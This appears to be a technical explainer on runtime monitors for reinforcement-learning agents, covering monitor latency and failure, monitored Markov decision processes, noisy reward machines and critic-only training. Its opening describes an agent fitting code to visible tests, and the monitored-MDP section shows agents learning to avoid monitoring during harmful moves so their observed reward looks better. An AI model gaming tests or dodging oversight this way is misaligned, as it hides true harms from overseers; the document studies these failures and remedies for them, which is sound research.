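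It can be hard to tell which of these an agent has learned from. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent working on Carbon, a software library for dates. The agent noticed that the visible tests set certain conversion factors to their default values and expected calendar arithmetic, so it wrote code that behaved differently when the factors had other values. The paper classifies this as fitting the code to the visible tests, which risks failure in other cases. But if the written instructions didn't specify the correct behavior, the tests may have been the agent's only evidence of what the library's users expected.

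## What happens when the monitor is missing, wrong or costly

A policy that takes a monitor's score as an input needs the monitor to run in deployment, and the score must arrive on time and on the same scale as in training. The table compares the four uses.

| Where the output goes | Needed in deployment | Work when the developer adds a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | nothing | more training, same network |
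| Policy input | the monitor and its sensors | a larger input layer and more training |
| Critic alone | nothing | a larger critic and more training |
| Held out | nothing | one more evaluation |

### Running a monitor beside the policy

An STL monitor can run with little computation. Recalculating "always" from scratch over a 100-step window means comparing 100 values at every step, but a streaming algorithm deletes any value that can no longer be the minimum. After gaps of 14, 12, 9 and 13 metres, it keeps only 9 and 13, because the 9 is lower than the two earlier values and will stay in the window longer. Each value enters and leaves the list once, so the average work per step stays small however long the window is. Yamaguchi and colleagues use such an algorithm in RTAMT for readings that arrive at irregular times. For readings at a fixed rate, their monitors use a bounded amount of computing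 resources, and the library can run the repeated calculations in C++ instead of slower Python.

A language-model judge takes far longer to run. If a policy acts 20 times a second and the judge takes one second to reply, each verdict arrives 20 steps late.

A monitor that waits for a formula's horizon to pass also delivers its verdict late. With a horizon of five seconds, a car at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres before the verdict arrives. A policy can learn to act on late verdicts if they were equally late in training. It is more likely to fail if the simulator delivered verdicts immediately and the real system delivers them late.

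A monitor can also keep reporting after a sensor has failed. RTAMT's interface to the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for connecting robot software, runs the monitor at a fixed rate on the latest message from each sensor. Judging from the published code, if a distance sensor stops sending after a reading of 30 metres, the monitor will keep reporting a margin of 20. The developer should check the age of each reading as well as its value.

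The scale of a monitor's output matters because training software often standardises inputs by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If the margin averaged 20 metres in training, with a standard deviation of 10, a margin of 5 metres reaches the network as −1.5. If a replacement monitor reports the same margin in feet, as 16.4, the network receives −0.36, as if the margin were about three times as large. Some scores also need a cap. In the extension of STL that separates inputs from outputs, a conditional requirement whose condition never occurs can score plus infinity, which a network can't use.

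Filling in a zero when the monitor fails is dangerous because 0 is also a valid reading. A raw margin of 0 means the car is exactly at the limit, while a standardised 0 means an average margin, here a comfortable 20 metres. It is safer to add an input that shows whether the monitor is working, and to switch the monitor off at random during training so that the policy learns what to do without it.

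Adding a formula later requires another input to the policy network. If the policy receives 20 readings and two scores, a third score makes 23 inputs, and the trained network has no weights for the new one. The developer can add these weights, set them to zero so that the policy's behaviour is unchanged at first, and then continue training.

### When the agent can't see its reward

A monitor can be missing during training too. A person who grades a household robot isn't always at home, and a developer may not want to pay for a judge at every step. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem.

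A monitored Markov decision process has two parts. The environment has states, actions and rewards, as usual. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards, and it determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward. At each step, the agent chooses an action for each part, such as "move left" and "ask for monitoring". It then sees either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means that the reward exists but is hidden. The agent should maximise

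(r₀ + m₀) + γ(r₁ + m₁) + γ²(r₂ + m₂) + …

where r is the environment's reward, seen or unseen, and m is the monitor's own reward, which is often a cost. Hidden rewards count in full. If the robot spills water while its owner is out, the spill is as bad as it would have been with the owner watching.

An algorithm needs a rule for handling ⊥, which it receives in place of a hidden reward. Suppose an agent moves between three places in a row, A, B and C. Moving from B to A gives a reward of −10, and moving back gives +2. A round trip between B and C gives +1 one way and −1 the other, so the best policy is to keep making that trip, for a total of 0. If the agent can choose when to be monitored and counts hidden rewards as zero, it can avoid monitoring on the way to A and be monitored on the way back. It will then prefer the round trip to A, because the observed total is 2 even though the true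 total is −8.

Parisi and colleagues tested several rules on a grid of nine cells. Reaching the goal adds 1 to the reward, stepping on a penalty cell subtracts 10, and each monitored step subtracts 0.2. In two versions, the agent can ask for monitoring at any step. In the third, it turns monitoring on and off by pressing a button in one of the cells. The best policy reaches the goal safely without unneeded monitoring. The table shows which rules led to that policy after 10,000 steps, and the results were the same in all 100 random seeds.

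| Rule for a hidden reward | No penalties | Penalties | Penalties and button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | no | no | no |
| Ignore the step | no | no | no |
| Learn separate values for the two rewards | yes | yes | no |
| Predict the reward | yes | yes | yes |

An agent that counts hidden rewards as zero asks for monitoring at the goal, because the goal reward minus the monitoring penalty (1 − 0.2) is more than 0. It walks over penalty cells without monitoring, since it then counts the penalties as zero. An agent that ignores steps with hidden rewards never learns what happens on them, so it asks for monitoring everywhere. In the button version, this second agent acts at random whenever the monitor is off.

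The successful method keeps a table of the average reward seen for each pair of environment state and action, and uses that average whenever the reward is hidden. The table doesn't record whether the monitor was on, so a penalty seen once also counts on unmonitored steps. This removes the incentive to avoid the monitor, but only because the designers built the method around the fact that monitoring doesn't change the true reward.

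Parisi and colleagues prove that this method finds the best policy under three conditions. The agent must be able to reach every combination of environment and monitor states from every other, every reward must be visible in some circumstances, and any reward the monitor shows must be the true one. A learned judge that makes mistakes violates the third condition. Hidden rewards also slow learning. When rewards were noisy, an agent that always saw them learned up to twice as fast as one that didn't.

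### The plant-watering experiments

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the table with a neural network that predicts rewards. Their simulated robot looks after eight plants on a 10×10 grid, a task for which a table would need more than 10¹⁸ states. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for watering the floor. In the first experiment, it also loses 0.2 on each step that it asks to see the reward.

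Over ten random seeds, the agent that predicted its rewards did best and soon stopped asking for monitoring. The agent that counted hidden rewards as zero asked all the time, while the agent that ignored them asked only when it watered plants. This reverses the pattern on the small grid and is hard to explain, because an agent that counts hidden rewards as zero gains nothing by taking a penalty of 0.2 to be monitored while it walks. Both agents kept taking penalties for monitoring that the task didn't require.

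In a second experiment, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. It learned to water plants properly in both halves and earned nearly as much reward on the right as on the left. No algorithm can guarantee this result, because the robot's experience would have been the same if watering had been harmful on the right. The robot succeeded because the same rule happened to hold in both halves.

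A third experiment violated that assumption. Mohammedalamen and Bowling put four cacti in the unmonitored half, with a penalty of 1 for watering one. The agent watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, even though its inputs distinguished the two. This kind of error is the main risk of predicting missing scores when a monitor covers only some situations.

Their remedy trains 500 reward networks from different starting points. The networks' predictions tend to be similar in familiar cases and to differ in new ones. The most cautious version repeatedly draws ten networks and improves the policy using the one that predicts the lowest reward. In a room with new kinds of plant in the unmonitored half, the ordinary agent watered one new kind about four times per episode, more often than it watered the familiar plants in the monitored half. That estimate is very uncertain, with a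 95% interval from 0.8 to 8 over 30 seeds. The cautious agent watered that kind about a fifth as often, and watered familiar plants 16 to 29% more than the ordinary agent did.

### Paying to learn

An agent can learn to predict hidden rewards only if it first observes enough rewards, and common exploration methods can prevent this. Many algorithms optimistically assume that anything untried is valuable, try it, and lower the estimate if the reward is less than expected. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, describe a corridor with a small coin nearby, a large coin further away, and a button that makes rewards visible but carries a penalty. An optimistic agent expects both coins to be equally valuable, so it takes the near one without pressing the button. It doesn't see the reward, so it never corrects its estimate and keeps taking the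 near coin.

Their algorithm learns a separate exploration policy that seeks out the state-action pair the agent has tried least. This policy doesn't depend on rewards, so hidden rewards can't mislead it. Across four environments and several kinds of monitor, with 100 seeds each, the algorithm was the only method tested that found the best policy in the great majority of runs.

An agent that tries everything equally wastes effort if some rewards can never be seen. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that alternates between two kinds of episode. In one, it looks for rewards it has never seen, and in the other, it pursues reward but assumes the lowest possible value for any reward it hasn't seen. This is safer but may give up gains, because an unseen reward could be the best one available.

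The newer algorithm beat the 2024 one on 43 of 48 test problems and roughly matched it on the other five. It also learned a task in which the monitor, when switched on, showed the reward only 5% of the time. An agent that knew in advance how the monitor worked needed about 30% fewer steps. Both algorithms count visits to individual states, so neither applies directly to a driving agent or a language model.

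### False readings and the monitor's memory

A wrong reading can do more harm if it changes a monitor's memory than if it only affects a short-term score. A false reading in a sliding window disappears after a fixed number of steps, but a reward machine that wrongly moves to "A visited" may stay there for the rest of the episode. If a detector falsely reports a visit on 1% of steps, the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is 63%.

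*Perfect Observability is a Myth* (Verma, Shah and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to deal with this. It studies restraining bolts, separate components that impose rules on an agent by adding rewards. The bolt uses image classifiers to estimate the probability of facts such as "the agent is in the top-right corner". A fact counts as true if its probability is at least 0.5, and it can then move the rule's automaton to a new state, which the policy receives as an input. If the probability is between 0.5 and 0.9, the agent also receives a small penalty.

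The penalty encourages the agent to follow the rules in ways that the classifier can recognise, but it does not protect against a classifier that is confidently wrong. One rule on a 6×6 grid let the agent visit either of two corners for equal reward. The classifier for the bottom-left corner never output a probability above 0.87, and the agent went to the top-right. Agents followed all four grid rules, but Verma and colleagues judged this by inspecting the behaviour and did not train agents without the penalty for comparison. In the video game Breakout, the agent failed to learn its rule.

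Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, keep track of the uncertainty instead. Their agents receive true rewards in training, but in both training and deployment they must estimate the reward machine's state from imperfect detectors. In their running example, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite.

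The naive method, one of three that Li and colleagues compare, treats the detector's best guess as fact. Suppose a cell holds pyrite, but the detector gives it a 60% chance of holding gold. When the robot digs there, the state machine moves to "has gold", and every later estimate builds on that error.

The second method, independent belief updating, keeps a probability for each machine state. After one dig in that cell, it gives a 60% chance that the robot has gold. After a second dig it gives 84%, and after a third 94%, because it treats each dig as new evidence. But the cell either holds gold or doesn't, so the correct figure is still 60%. The estimate could therefore approach 100% even if the robot keeps digging in a cell with no gold.

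The third method, TDM, predicts the machine's state directly from the history of observations, so it can learn that digging twice in the same cell adds nothing. The table shows whether each method would give correct beliefs if its detector were ideal.

| Method | What the detector estimates | Environment fully observed | Environment partly observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | which events occurred | yes | no |
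| Independent belief updating | a probability for each set of events | yes | no |
| TDM | a probability for each machine state | yes | yes |

Real detectors are imperfect, and in the gold example the first two methods fail even when the robot observes its position exactly. Li and colleagues report that, in experiments on several harder tasks, using the machine's structure sped up learning and increased total reward despite the uncertainty. A developer who gives a policy an uncertain monitor state should therefore supply probabilities and check how the monitor combines repeated readings.

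Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, also learn the machine itself from noisy readings. Their algorithm chooses the machine that minimizes the length of its rules plus a penalty for each recorded history it fails to explain. It can therefore leave a few unreliable histories unexplained if fitting them would make the machine much more complicated. When an episode no longer seems to fit the current machine, the algorithm learns a new one. Agents using the learned machines performed about as well as agents with hand-written machines and better than agents with a recurrent network.

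### Giving the output to the critic alone

A developer can avoid running the monitor after training by giving its output only to the critic, an arrangement called asymmetric actor-critic. This can make learning more reliable because the critic can assign different values to situations in which the policy receives the same input.

Suppose the robot that must visit A and then B starts in the hallway between them and receives a reward of 1 for finishing, with γ = 0.9. Under the best policy, the hallway has a value of 0.81 before the robot visits A, when the reward is three moves away, and 1 afterwards, when it is one move away. A critic that receives only the position learns an average of about 0.9. The correct first move, towards A, gives a discounted return of 0.81, so the error is about −0.09 and training discourages the move. If the critic also receives whether the robot has visited A, it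 learns the value 0.81 for the starting state and the error is zero.

A better critic doesn't help a policy that receives only its position and has no memory. That policy still needs seven moves on average instead of three.

Giving the monitor's output only to the critic works if the policy can recover the missing fact. A recurrent policy can remember that it was in room A, and a policy without memory can rely on a hallway light that stays on after the visit. Memory isn't enough if the robot never observed the evidence. Suppose a scanner in room A registers each visit only half the time and only the monitor receives the result. If the policy also gets the result as an input, the robot needs five moves on average. Without it, even a robot with perfect memory needs seven on average, because it has to try room B or revisit room A without knowing whether its last visit counted.

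More generally, Li and colleagues prove that showing an agent the true events doesn't change the best policy if the agent already observes the full state of the environment and can use its history. Seeing the true events can change the best policy if the agent observes only part of the state.

When the policy is recurrent, the critic should receive the policy's memory as well as the monitor's output. Two robots in the same place at the same stage may have different memories and so behave differently, which gives them different chances of success.

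None of the control experiments above compared critic-only use with a policy input, but Sootla and colleagues' pendulum tasks suggest where critic-only use would work. It should be enough on the simpler task, where agents did well without the budget input. Agents did not do well without that input on the double pendulum, and a better critic would help there only if they could estimate the budget from their own observations.

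### Teaching a student without the monitor

Another way to remove the monitor is to train two policies. A teacher learns with the monitor's output as an input, and a student then learns to choose the same actions without that output. It is best to let the student act during this stage and record what the teacher would have done at each step, so that the student also learns to recover from its own mistakes.

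Copying can be easier than learning from rewards, because the student gets a correct action at every step. In the hallway, a student with memory can learn to turn towards A first and B second. A student without memory learns to choose at random, because the teacher turns each way equally often.

A student can also do worse than a policy trained on rewards with the same inputs. Suppose, under the earlier rule of 10 metres on dry roads and 20 metres in rain, that the two conditions are equally common and only the teacher knows the weather. A student trained to minimise its squared error will keep a gap of 15 metres, which is needlessly large on dry roads and breaks the rule in rain. With a large enough penalty for violations, a policy trained on rewards, with a critic that knows the weather, would learn to always keep 20 metres.

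The student may also miss chances to gather information it lacks. A light tap on the brakes could reveal whether the road is slippery, but the teacher already has that information, so it never demonstrates the test. Training the student on rewards after it has copied the teacher gives it a chance to discover such actions and to correct the 15-metre compromise.
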